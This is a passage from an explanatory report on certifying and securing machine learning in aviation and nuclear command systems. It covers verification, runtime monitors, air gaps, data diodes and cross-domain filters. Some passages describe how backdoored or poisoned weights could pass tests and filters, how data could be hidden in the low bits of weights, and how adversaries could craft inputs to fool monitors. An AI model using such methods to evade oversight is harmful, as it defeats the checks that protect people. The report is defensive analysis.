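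Suppose somebody replaces the weights with 0.001, 0.2 and −7. The program still classifies the missile and the airliner correctly, but a research balloon drifting at 40 km now scores about 0.7, so the program reports it as a missile. With the original weights, the balloon would have scored 0.003. Coverage is still complete because it measures the code, which has not changed.

Larger networks add one more branch because their units commonly use ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A single image will usually send thousands of values down both sides of that branch. Some researchers have instead counted how many of the network's units a set of tests activates. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that raising this count produced less natural test inputs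 and exposed fewer defects.

A deeper problem with tracing is that some tasks have no complete requirements to trace. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives perception in poor visibility as a task that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Nobody can write a complete requirement for what a power line looks like in fog, which is much of the reason for using a neural network.

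### Security under DO-326A

Verifiers working under DO-178C look for developers' unintentional mistakes, whereas a nuclear cross-check team also looks for sabotage. Aviation handles attackers through a separate standard, DO-326A, which RTCA published in 2014. It covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data.

Engineers following DO-326A define a boundary around the aircraft's systems and list the ports, radio links and maintenance connections that cross it. They work out what harm an attacker could do through each one and rate that harm by its effect on the aircraft, as they would for an accidental failure. If the risk is too high, they add protections and test whether they work. Companion documents describe the methods and cover aircraft already in service.

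This process would protect a network's weights file quite well, since the file enters the aircraft through a known connection and the loader can reject any file without a valid digital signature. It is less suited to other attacks on a model. For example, an attacker could alter the training data years before the aircraft exists. DO-326A also excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance, so it appears not to cover a misleading pattern painted beside a runway and picked up by a camera in the normal way.

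EUROCAE's working group on AI is working on a draft report on information security concerns in AI-based aviation systems. The group's page, *WG-114*, lists a target date of 31 December 2026.

### How much testing would be enough

If nobody can interpret a network's weights, an obvious alternative is to test it as a black box until its record shows whether it is reliable enough. How long that takes depends on how rare failures have to be.

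Suppose a program fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it survives n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a program with that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that a classifier errs less than once in 100 tracks takes about 300 tracks without an error. For large airliners, regulators conventionally want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the same calculation takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and if engineers then change the software, strictly speaking they have to restart the test.

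Aviation's one-in-a-billion target applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate even to ordinary software inside them. Regulators instead accept evidence about how developers wrote and checked the code. That evidence is weaker for a neural network, so regulators must rely more on testing in the case where testing is least adequate.

Simulation can shorten the time testing takes. Ten thousand copies of a network, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. However, the result would apply only to the simulated world. If the simulator misrepresents reality once in every million hours, no amount of simulation can support a claim about failures that occur once in a billion hours.

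A missile warning model could perhaps be tested for false reports, but testing it for missed attacks is much harder. If commanders will tolerate one false missile report from the model in 100 years, testers would need about 300 years' worth of sensor data without a false report. If the satellites make 1,000 detections a day, that is roughly 110 million detections, which a large archive combined with simulation might supply. Correctly identifying all of about 30 test attacks would show only that the model misses fewer than one in ten, and there are no real nuclear attacks to test on.

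The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use, but an adversary deliberately picks cases unlike the tests. A model could pass 110 million ordinary detections and still contain a backdoor, because the trigger would almost certainly not appear in any of them.

### Learning assurance and the unfinished standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in replacing the evidence that developers cannot produce for a neural network. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported on an early joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. The study set out a framework called learning assurance, in which developers justify the data and the training process that produced the weights instead of tracing lines of code to requirements.

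Developers first define the conditions in which the network will work, such as the range of altitudes, weather and sensor types. Then they check that the data represents those conditions, that the labels are right, and that the examples for the final tests play no part in training. After training, they measure how much worse the network does on new data and how far small disturbances change its output. They repeat some of these checks on the aircraft's own computer, because converting a network to run on different hardware can change its results.

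Checking that the data is complete can be an enormous job. If ten conditions matter and engineers divide each into five ranges, there are almost ten million combinations. Many will be impossible or unimportant, but somebody has to justify leaving them out. An EASA-sponsored research project on approving machine learning looked at methods for data completeness, robustness and performance on new data.

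EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. This is clearer than the nuclear manual about what counts as a network's source. EASA also suggests that regulators ask how developers protected their datasets, but most of the checks are meant to catch data that is unrepresentative or wrong by accident. A few hundred poisoned examples could lie well inside the permitted conditions and hardly affect the overall statistics.

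EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels by how it relates to the human user. At Level 0, it processes information with no link to a decision, and at Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. A missile-warning model that helped officers interpret sensor data would be only at Level 1, assistance, even though a mistake could start a war. The level alone would be a poor guide to the danger, but EASA also requires more evidence when the safety risk is greater and when people rely more heavily on the system.

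EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The Air Force's exemption for aircraft mission planning software depends instead on whether an operator enters the data by hand. EASA's condition is better for a model that recommends targets, because an officer can type in coordinates without being able to check them.

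These European rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act and says it could later extend to other areas of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular branches of aviation. EASA published a new draft of its technical guidance in June 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards those branch-specific requirements.

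The industry standard for machine learning in aviation is behind schedule. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, compared existing aerospace standards with the way developers build machine learning systems and set out what a new standard would need. The draft standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, went out for public comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial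 and error, is due in mid-2027.

The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has not published a comparable set of technical requirements. Its plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, appeared in July 2024. In slides on the roadmap, FAA officials (FAA, 2024) distinguish "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. They favour moving in small steps and using existing regulation as far as possible. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine learning research, rules out relying on traditional design assurance for such systems. The two positions are compatible if the legal duty to show that an aircraft is safe stays the same and the accepted ways of showing it change.

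*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report based on three years of work, takes a similar view. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

The US Air Force approves the airworthiness of its own aircraft and has issued short guidance on learning software. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) does not prohibit such software, but warns programme offices that it typically fails some of the service's expectations for safety-critical code. Offices may have to develop special system designs and tailored standards, and should consult the airworthiness engineers early. The advisory applies to every aircraft the service operates, including its nuclear bombers, so a network in a bomber's flight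 controls could need tailored airworthiness standards. If the network also interacted with a critical signal, it could need deviations from the nuclear manual as well.

The Air Force advisory classifies neural networks as "non-deterministic algorithms", and EUROCAE uses similar language. The FAA slides more accurately describe learned AI as deterministic, but determinism does not help anyone predict what a network will do with an untested input.

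### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification can cover inputs that were never tested. An engineer states a property mathematically, and a program either proves that the property holds for every input in a given range or finds an input that violates it.

A single calculation proves that the track classifier, with its original weights, will never report an ordinary subsonic airliner as a missile. Both weights are positive, so the score can only rise with speed and altitude. Among all objects slower than 300 m/s and lower than 15 km, the highest possible score is therefore at 300 m/s and 15 km, where p is about 0.002. The altered weights also pass, with a highest score of 0.02, even though they misclassify a balloon, because a proof covers only the stated property and the balloon flies above 15 km.

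The best-known work on a realistic network concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers computed a table of the best advice for each encounter with another aircraft: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights, and takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds.

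*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying fast towards the drone.

The Reluplex program searches for a counterexample. Each ReLU unit either passes its input through or outputs zero, and once the program fixes that choice for every unit, the network reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities that a standard algorithm can solve. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ sets of choices, or about 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex leaves the choices open for as long as it can. It calculates the range of values that can reach each unit and splits a unit into two cases only if it has to. If no case contains a counterexample, Reluplex has proved the property.

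Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which that property applied, in a total of about eight hours. Another property, about distant and slow intruders, took around 110 hours, and Reluplex timed out on 4 of the 45 networks. It also found a fault in one network, which could give the wrong advice after an earlier "weak left" even though the aircraft were far apart in altitude.

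Later tools are much faster. By 2022, the yearly competition for network verifiers included an image classifier with more than 100 million weights. But the range of inputs matters as much as the size of the network. The properties for that classifier concerned small changes to individual images, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs cover whole regions of possible encounters. Such broad proofs have mostly been limited to far smaller networks.

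Images pose another problem, because nobody has a formula for what a coastline looks like. For the missile's navigation network in the previous section, engineers could take one stored radar image and prove that changing each pixel by up to two shades never moves the estimated position by more than 50 metres. They could repeat this for thousands of images, but the proofs would cover only images within two shades per pixel of a stored one. An attacker might change ten pixels a great deal or shift the whole picture sideways.

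A verifier's arithmetic can also differ from that of the computer running the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used tiny rounding differences to build adversarial examples for networks that had been verified as robust. Such cases rarely arise by accident, but an attacker can search for them.

ACAS Xu was unusually well suited to these methods because its inputs were a few physical quantities and its designers already had a table of good answers. A missile-warning model might take equally simple inputs, and engineers could prove that it never reports slow, low objects as missiles. But they could not write a comparable property for separating an attack from a space launch, because the two can look alike for the first few minutes.

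### Proofs about the code around the network

Proving properties of ordinary code used to take so much work that few projects tried it. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel that keeps programs separate from one another, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that such proofs now take much less work. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its Claude models to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years.

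The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the test programs would not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs cover 239 test programs and use a mathematical model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The project took a few weeks.

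Nobody has to trust Claude to rely on the proofs, because a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker will reject an invalid proof however convincing it looks. Certifiers could therefore accept a proof from a source they would never allow to write nuclear software, as long as they trusted the checker and agreed with the statement it had checked.

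Agreeing on what to prove is now harder than proving it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to describing the system and its intended behaviour correctly. They work for a company that sells verification services, but Anthropic's project supports their argument. Its proofs rule out crashes and memory errors in the modelled environment, but a library can return the wrong answer without crashing.

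These proofs could help secure the code around a neural network. Attackers often take over computers through memory errors, and a proof could show that no image or message, however malformed, would trigger one in the program that reads it. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, announced in August that it had completed the proof of isolation between programs for a common family of ARM processors. On a kernel with this proof, a compromised map program could not alter the network's weights or read another program's data, as long as the proof's assumptions about the hardware and set-up hold. Certifiers would still have to test the system, and the U.S. Air Force requires the final cross-check to run on production-equivalent hardware or a demonstrably equivalent simulation.

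A proof about the code does not show that the weights are right. Suppose engineers prove that the track classifier's code never crashes, whatever weights it loads. Someone then changes the speed weight from 0.004 to −0.004, and the score for the missile at 100 km falls from 0.999 to about 0.000002. The program still runs without crashing, and the proof is still valid because it covered every possible weights file. Engineers could also prove that the compiled program calculates exactly the formula in the file, but the weights would still be wrong. To verify anything about how the model classifies tracks, they would need a proof about its particular weights, of the kind Reluplex produced for ACAS Xu.

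### Runtime assurance

Another aviation method, runtime assurance, works even if nobody can verify the network. A simple program monitors the aircraft and switches control to a simple backup if the aircraft is about to leave safe limits. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly and put much less trust in the network.

Take a drone that must never go below 150 metres while a neural network flies it. It is descending at 20 m/s. The backup autopilot needs half a second to take over and can then pull up at 5 m/s². The height it loses before levelling out is:

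v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres

So the monitor has to step in at 200 metres if the drone is descending at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s, the drone loses 105 metres of height and the monitor has to act at 255. Engineers should also assume that the network will do the worst thing possible during the half-second delay. If the network can steepen the dive at 5 m/s², the drone descending at 20 m/s needs about another 11 metres.

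The calculation makes no assumption about how the network works or who trained it. Even if a poisoned network ordered a dive into the ground, the monitor would take over in time. But the guarantee depends on a height reading that an attacker cannot corrupt and on isolating the monitor from the network, which is a good use for a kernel like seL4. The drone must also be able to recover from every state in which the monitor might act. An attacker could still make the network misbehave so often that the backup did most of the flying, and the mission would fail even though the drone stayed within its safety limits.

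The U.S. Air Force's nuclear manual describes a similar trade, in which a "keep alive" device would leave designers with less to prove about the reliability of the operating system and drivers on the main processor. The Air Force considers this approach viable for prearm consent and authorisation, but says it does not remove other monitoring duties. Separately, every nuclear critical processor must have a hardware timer that detects failures in its software, and the software must shut down safely when the timer gives a warning.

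The drone's monitor checks height and speed, so it can catch a network that is running normally but giving dangerous commands. The nuclear device checks only that the processor is still sending its message. Both systems have a safe state, however, since the drone can level out and a weapon can return to a state in which it cannot detonate.

A missile-warning model has no equivalent safe fallback. If a monitor flags the model's alarm as unreliable, reporting no attack may suppress a real warning, and passing the alarm on may help start a war by mistake. There is also no simple rule for triggering the monitor. An aircraft monitor can compare measured height above the ground with a limit that engineers choose in advance, such as 150 metres. A missile-warning monitor would have to determine whether a set of tracks amounts to an attack, which is the question the model was built to answer, and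 if it could do that reliably, the model would be unnecessary.

Engineers could still build a monitor for narrower faults. It could reject tracks that break the laws of motion, or flag a missile that is reported from satellite data but missing from radar when it should be in view. These checks would catch some corrupted outputs, but an adversary can aim for a false track that obeys the laws of motion, and the radar check takes minutes out of a warning that may last only 15. If the monitor found a fault, the safest response would probably be to withdraw the model's assessment and go back to the older rule-based software and the analysts. The analysts would need to have stayed in practice, and they would have less time than if the model had never been there.

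## Air gaps and what a machine learning component must carry across them

Proofs and monitors protect a model only as long as attackers cannot replace it or take over the computer that runs it. Isolation is the traditional way to keep attackers out, and its strictest form is the air gap, where a protected system has no connection to outside networks. *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025), a guide from Waterfall Security, which sells isolation equipment, rules out even a single cable, optical fibre or Wi-Fi link across the gap. People have to carry data in and out on discs or drives.

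An air gap suits a system that rarely needs anything from outside. A rule-based program can run for years on the same code and settings, but a machine learning model needs large files brought in, and its developers need to get records of its mistakes out. Most details of how nuclear command networks are isolated are secret, so the best public evidence comes from industrial plants, nuclear power stations and ordinary classified networks.

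### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Engineers following it group computers with similar security needs into zones and treat every connection between two zones as a conduit. They give each zone a target security level, from 1 for protection against accidental or casual misuse to 4 for protection against skilled attackers with large resources. Pawar, Lawrence and colleagues recommend making each conduit in a nuclear plant a chokepoint, where a gateway can check identities, filter traffic and keep a record.

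The standards also cover emergencies at a zone's boundary. *IEC 62443 FR*, part of the documentation for the industrial control product WinCC OA, lists requirements that include "island mode", which lets operators cut a zone off, and "fail close", which stops all traffic if the boundary device breaks down. Both could disrupt a model. If the model runs on a server outside the zone, island mode disconnects it just when operators suspect an attack. Failing closed is sensible for a factory that can keep running by itself, but a missile-warning centre cannot work without sensor data, so an attacker who crashed its boundary device could delay or block a real warning.

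The main American guidance is NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computers that control physical equipment. *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, summarises its recommended layout, in which a buffer zone separates the corporate network from the control systems and holds the services that both sides need. For example, a plant can send its readings to a server in the buffer zone, where office staff can view them without connecting to the plant.

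### One-way links at nuclear power plants

Nuclear power plants in the United States use a stricter version of this layout. A 2009 federal rule requires operators to protect the computers involved in safety, security and emergency response from cyberattack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described an acceptable design in the draft of a guide it finalised in 2023. The design has five concentric levels, with the safety and security computers in the innermost, Level 4. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers to enforce this with hardware, with a transmitter at the secure end and a receiver at the other.

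The NRC's approach could extend to the computers that train a model. The NRC counts a device as critical if it supports a critical system or offers a pathway an attacker could use to compromise one, and it treats hand-carried drives as an indirect connection. If a plant used a model for a safety function and the supplier trained it in a commercial data centre, each new weights file would create a pathway from the data centre to Level 4, even without a cable. The operator would have to secure that pathway or document why no attack could use it.

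Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) notes that designers of advanced reactors can start sorting systems into zones as early as the system-level design phase. That would also be a good time to decide where a model's training computers belong.

Isolation needs regular inspection as well as good design. In its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC's Office of the Inspector General judged the programme fundamentally robust, but noted that inspectors had found hundreds of deficiencies at American plants since 2022. The plants must apply 147 security controls, and the NRC has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, eight of them with less than a year's experience. This year the NRC began moving from inspections every two years to every three.

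The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) would also replace some prescriptive security requirements, including some for cybersecurity, with performance-based ones. This might make it easier to propose using a machine learning model at a plant, but the operator would still need evidence that the model performs securely.

### How a data diode works

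A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass in one direction only. In a typical design, a single optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. No software fault can send data backwards, because neither side has the hardware to do it. A firewall relies on software to decide which traffic to pass, so a fault or a wrong setting can let an attacker through.

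Ordinary network programs expect the receiver to acknowledge what it gets, which is impossible over a diode. Engineers solve this by putting a helper computer on each side:

1. The sending helper accepts a file from its own network and acknowledges it there.
2. It divides the file into numbered packets and adds extra data for detecting and repairing errors.
3. The packets cross the fibre.
4. The receiving helper reassembles the file and checks that it is complete.
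5. It opens a new connection on its own network and delivers the file.

The receiver cannot request a missing packet, which matters more for large files. A 140-gigabyte weights file split into packets of 1,400 bytes makes 100 million packets. If the link loses one packet in ten million, about ten will be lost, and the chance that the whole file arrives is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the sender transmits everything twice and the losses are independent, the chance that at least one packet is lost both times is about one in a million. Each transmission takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second.

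Power plants generally use diodes that let data flow only out, so that outsiders can't change the plant's controls, while classified networks generally use diodes that let data flow only in, to prevent leaks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Calculating robustness for boundary controls* names leakage as the primary risk when organisations connect networks of different sensitivity, but adds that networks needing high integrity and availability also require separation.

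Computer scientists formalised two policies for controlling information flow in the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model stops information from flowing from a more secret level to a less secret one, and the Biba model stops it from flowing from a less trusted level to a more trusted one. A missile-warning model needs both kinds of protection, because its data is secret and officers must be able to trust its output. If engineers applied both policies strictly, they could not bring in weights from a commercial supplier or send the supplier examples of the model's errors. In practice, they have to make exceptions and inspect whatever crosses the air gap.

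A diode does not inspect the data it passes, so an inward-facing one will deliver malware along with everything else, although it will stop the malware from sending data back out. The NRC warns that even an outward-facing diode is inadequate alone, because attackers can bypass it through suppliers, portable media, wireless devices or physical access.

### What a cross-domain filter can inspect

A cross-domain solution is an approved device that inspects and filters data moving between networks of different classification. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) gives examples of its use, from passing fixed-format messages between government and military systems to bringing bulk operational data into a classified network.

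In a typical transfer, the device first checks whether the sender may move this type of file to this destination. It strips away the network protocol, along with any attack hidden in it, and passes the contents through one or more filters. Some transfers also need a person's approval. The file then crosses a diode, and filters on the far side may inspect it again, so that an attacker who controls one side must still get past the other. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* describes a US government mandate for stricter designs of this kind. The company makes diodes, so it has a commercial interest in the mandate.

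Waterfall Security describes three kinds of filter. The simplest looks for known malware and misses anything new. Another, called content disarm and reconstruction, takes a document apart and rebuilds it without scripts or other active parts. The strictest extracts only content it recognises as good.

The strictest kind of filter works well for a short message with fixed fields. If a satellite report contains a time, a sensor number, a latitude and a longitude, the filter can reject a latitude of 95 degrees or a sensor number that does not exist. It cannot check whether the sensor detected anything, so a false launch report with valid coordinates will pass.

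### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The best-known attack on an isolated system is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It spread on USB drives and in infected engineering files. Windows had a previously unknown flaw in the way it displayed shortcut icons, so just viewing an infected drive's contents could run the malware. Virus scanners did not yet recognise Stuxnet, and the signature check accepted it because some of its components carried valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Stuxnet then changed the instructions to the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings.

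In 2008, malware later known as Agent.btz got into classified US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that it came from an infected flash drive inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. It spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems. Computers ran the program on the drive automatically, and there was no effective check on drives moved between the networks. The Pentagon temporarily banned flash drives.

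A more recent case involved espionage. In October 2024, the security company ESET reported that a group it calls GoldenJackal had reached air-gapped computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, and later at a European Union government organisation, where it was active between 2022 and 2024. In the embassy attack, the malware infected an internet-connected computer and waited for someone to plug in a USB drive. ESET thinks it then disguised itself on the drive as a folder, which a user opened on the isolated computer. The malware copied information from that computer to the drive and sent it out when the user plugged the drive back into the connected computer. The failure was allowing the same drive to move between the two computers without adequate inspection.

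All three attacks used the portable media that people relied on to keep an isolated system useful. Carrying less across would reduce the risk, but staff would have to go without some updates. Chatham House cites reports that a worm spread through the French navy's internal network in 2009 because staff had not installed Microsoft's updates. Installing updates can also be dangerous. The Department of Defense describes a case at a NASA facility where a reboot after a security patch stopped the monitoring equipment on a large oven. The fire that followed destroyed spacecraft hardware, and nobody noticed it for three and a half hours because the reboot had also interfered with the alarm.

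This does not mean that attackers could do the same to NC3. Chatham House notes that some experts doubt the scale of the threat, because an attacker would have to map a secret and complicated system, find a way in, defeat its backups and test the malware somewhere. The attacker might also have to adapt the malware again after any change to the system's configuration. Building a model on a commercial or openly available one would remove some of that protection, because an attacker could study a similar model in private.

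### What a model has to move

A model adds traffic in both directions.

| Material | Direction | What a filter can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In | File format and permitted values | Wrong labels and carefully poisoned examples |
| Weights | In | Size, number format and embedded code | What the numbers make the model do |
| Software libraries | In | Known malware and the supplier's signature | New malware and hidden faults |
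| Updates | In | The same properties as in the original files | Unwanted changes in the model's behaviour |
| Logs | Out | Fixed fields such as times and scores | Secrets encoded in a pattern of valid values |
| Errors and corrections | Out | Format and classification markings | What the mistakes reveal about blind spots |
| New examples | Out | Format and classification markings | What the data reveals about the sensors |

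Developers can reduce what crosses the air gap by training the model outside the protected network and bringing in only the weights and the software. But a missile-warning model needs secret sensor data, so the training network would have to be classified too. Training inside the protected network instead requires powerful computers there and a steady supply of data and software libraries. Either way, if developers start from a commercial model, they have to bring its weights in at least once.

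Moving data out could be just as awkward. If the satellites made 1,000 detections a day and each record took up one megabyte, a year's records would come to 365 gigabytes of data about what the sensors can see. An error count would be much safer to release, but developers could not retrain the model with it.

Weights are especially difficult to inspect. A large language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Someone who read one weight per second without a break would need about 2,200 years to read them all. By comparison, a configuration file might have 100 lines, each with a name and a permitted range. A reviewer could read it in a few minutes, and a filter could check every field.

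A filter could also read all 70 billion weights in a few minutes, but nobody knows what each one should be. The same problem appears in the track classifier from the earlier sections, which has only three weights. Its original values were 0.004 for speed, 0.05 for altitude and −8 for b. Suppose engineers leave room for retraining and allow 0 to 0.01 for speed, 0 to 0.1 for altitude and −10 to −5 for b. An attacker could submit 0.01, 0.1 and −5. Every field is within its range, but a fighter jet flying at 600 m/s at an altitude of 15 km now scores 0.92, and the program reports it as a missile. With the original weights, it would have scored 0.008.

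A filter could disarm and rebuild the file by copying the numbers into a new one without any embedded code. This would help a little, but a backdoor in the numbers would survive. The numbers can also hide data. An attacker who controls the last bit of each of 70 billion weights can store 8.75 gigabytes, usually with little effect on the model's answers. Malware already inside the network could read this data as instructions. The same method could smuggle secrets out if a weights file ever leaves the network. A filter could destroy the hidden data by rounding the numbers, but the rounded file would no longer match the one that developers had tested and signed.

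Small networks offer a better option. Each of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks from the previous section would take only about 26 kilobytes at two bytes per weight. A transfer station could run a verification program like Reluplex on such a network and reject any weights file that fails, much as a filter rejects an impossible latitude. Nobody has a comparable check for a 140-gigabyte model.

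### What encryption, signatures and write-once discs prove

The U.S. Air Force devotes a chapter of its nuclear software manual to moving critical software and data between secure locations. Since the manual counts data files as software, these rules would cover the weights of a neural network in a nuclear weapon system. The rules do not cover early-warning computers, but they are the most detailed public indication of how the Air Force protects files in transit.

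Developers must use encryption, digital signatures or something similar to protect critical software sent by radio or through any medium outside the weapon system's control. The Air Force prefers encryption, and the National Security Agency should approve the method. The requirement doesn't apply if the weapon system stores the software in a form that cannot be corrupted and verifies it at every restart. If the protection falls short, any system that could modify the software may need the strictest kind of cross-check analysis. For a model, those systems might include the servers that store the weights on their way from the training network.

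Files on a rewritable drive need protection that reveals tampering. A common method is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. A 140-gigabyte file contains 1.12 trillion bits, and changing any one of them produces a completely different hash. To sign the file, the developer calculates its hash and processes it with a private key. The recipient recalculates the hash and uses the matching public key to check the signature.

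The rules for write-once discs are stricter. Developers must use a fresh disc, record everything in a single session and close the disc to further recording. They must also compare the copy with the original bit for bit, using different software from the program that wrote it, because a faulty or malicious recording program might report that a bad copy was perfect. A 140-gigabyte model would fill about 30 ordinary DVDs, while the ACAS Xu networks would easily fit on one CD.

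If developers follow all these steps, the recipient can be confident that nobody has altered the approved weights in transit. Encryption also keeps a thief from copying the model on the way. But none of these steps provides evidence about the training data or how the model will behave. If an attacker poisoned the model before the developer signed it, the signature protects the poisoned version. If an attacker has stolen the signing key, as happened with Stuxnet, a valid signature does not show who approved the file.

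The NRC's advice on updating computers behind a diode has a similar gap. The agency accepts an update if several different security measures ensure that it contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it in transit. A backdoored weights file could meet both conditions.

### Models on classified networks and in industrial control

Large models already run on isolated American networks. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed a model based on GPT-4 in an offline cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files but did not learn from them or from users' questions. In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions of Claude for agencies that work in classified environments, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

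These projects show that a very large model can cross an air gap and work without the internet. They provide much less evidence about security, because the companies have not published the checks that the weights went through. A classified network can also have many thousands of users, so a model's presence on one does not make it suitable for nuclear command.

Governments have been more cautious about AI in industrial control. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to keep humans responsible for safety and not to let large language models make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system, so that the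 system has no permanent connection into the plant.

This arrangement fits the Air Force's proposal for an AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data. The missile systems could send their records out through a diode, and an attacker who took over the model would have no network route back. But people would still act on the model's advice, so a false prediction could affect the missile systems by leading a technician to replace a healthy part. The technician can usually test the part first, but an officer who receives a false attack assessment has far less time to check it.

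### Is modernised NC3 still isolated?

NC3 as a whole has never been strictly air-gapped, because it has to reach satellites, aircraft and submarines by radio. Its older parts are isolated in a looser sense, by dedicated links, encryption and analogue equipment that an outsider cannot easily reach from the internet. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, warn that the move to digital interfaces, switches and networks will open more routes for cyberattack throughout the system. Ahmad, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2021), in *A Review on C3I Systems' Security*, similarly conclude that newer technologies such as cloud computing have raised the risk of sophisticated attacks on military command systems in general.

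The Pentagon is also moving towards a mix of government, commercial and allied satellites. Hays and Mineiro accept that this mix benefits most missions but say it is not necessarily the best choice for NC3. They worry that nuclear surety is not the main concern of the organisations now buying the equipment. Encryption can prevent a commercial satellite operator from reading a message or altering it undetected, but the operator, or an attacker inside its network, can still block the message.

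The case for these links rests on availability. In 2017, General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, called the existing missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". General Chance Saltzman, the Space Force's chief, has asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command and control were spread over 400 of them. Suppose an attack on each satellite has a 90% chance of success and the outcomes are independent. The chance that none survives is then 53% with six satellites and negligible with 400, of which about 40 should survive.

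That calculation works for missiles fired at satellites one by one. It is much less reliable for cyberattacks, because 400 satellites of the same design probably run the same software, and one flaw could disable them all. Likewise, if every satellite uses the same model weights to separate missile plumes from background heat, an input that fools one may fool the others. A large constellation needs some variety in its software and models to be as resilient against hackers as against missiles.

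Some engineers want to rely less on isolation and more on "zero trust", in which a network checks the identity and permissions of every user and device each time they ask for access, even if they are already inside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is researching whether this could replace or supplement the layered security levels at nuclear plants, particularly for small and advanced reactors. Zero trust would suit a command system that depends on shared networks, and it could stop a stolen laptop from reaching a model's weights. However, a compromised satellite with valid credentials could still pass these checks and send false data to a warning model.

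## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

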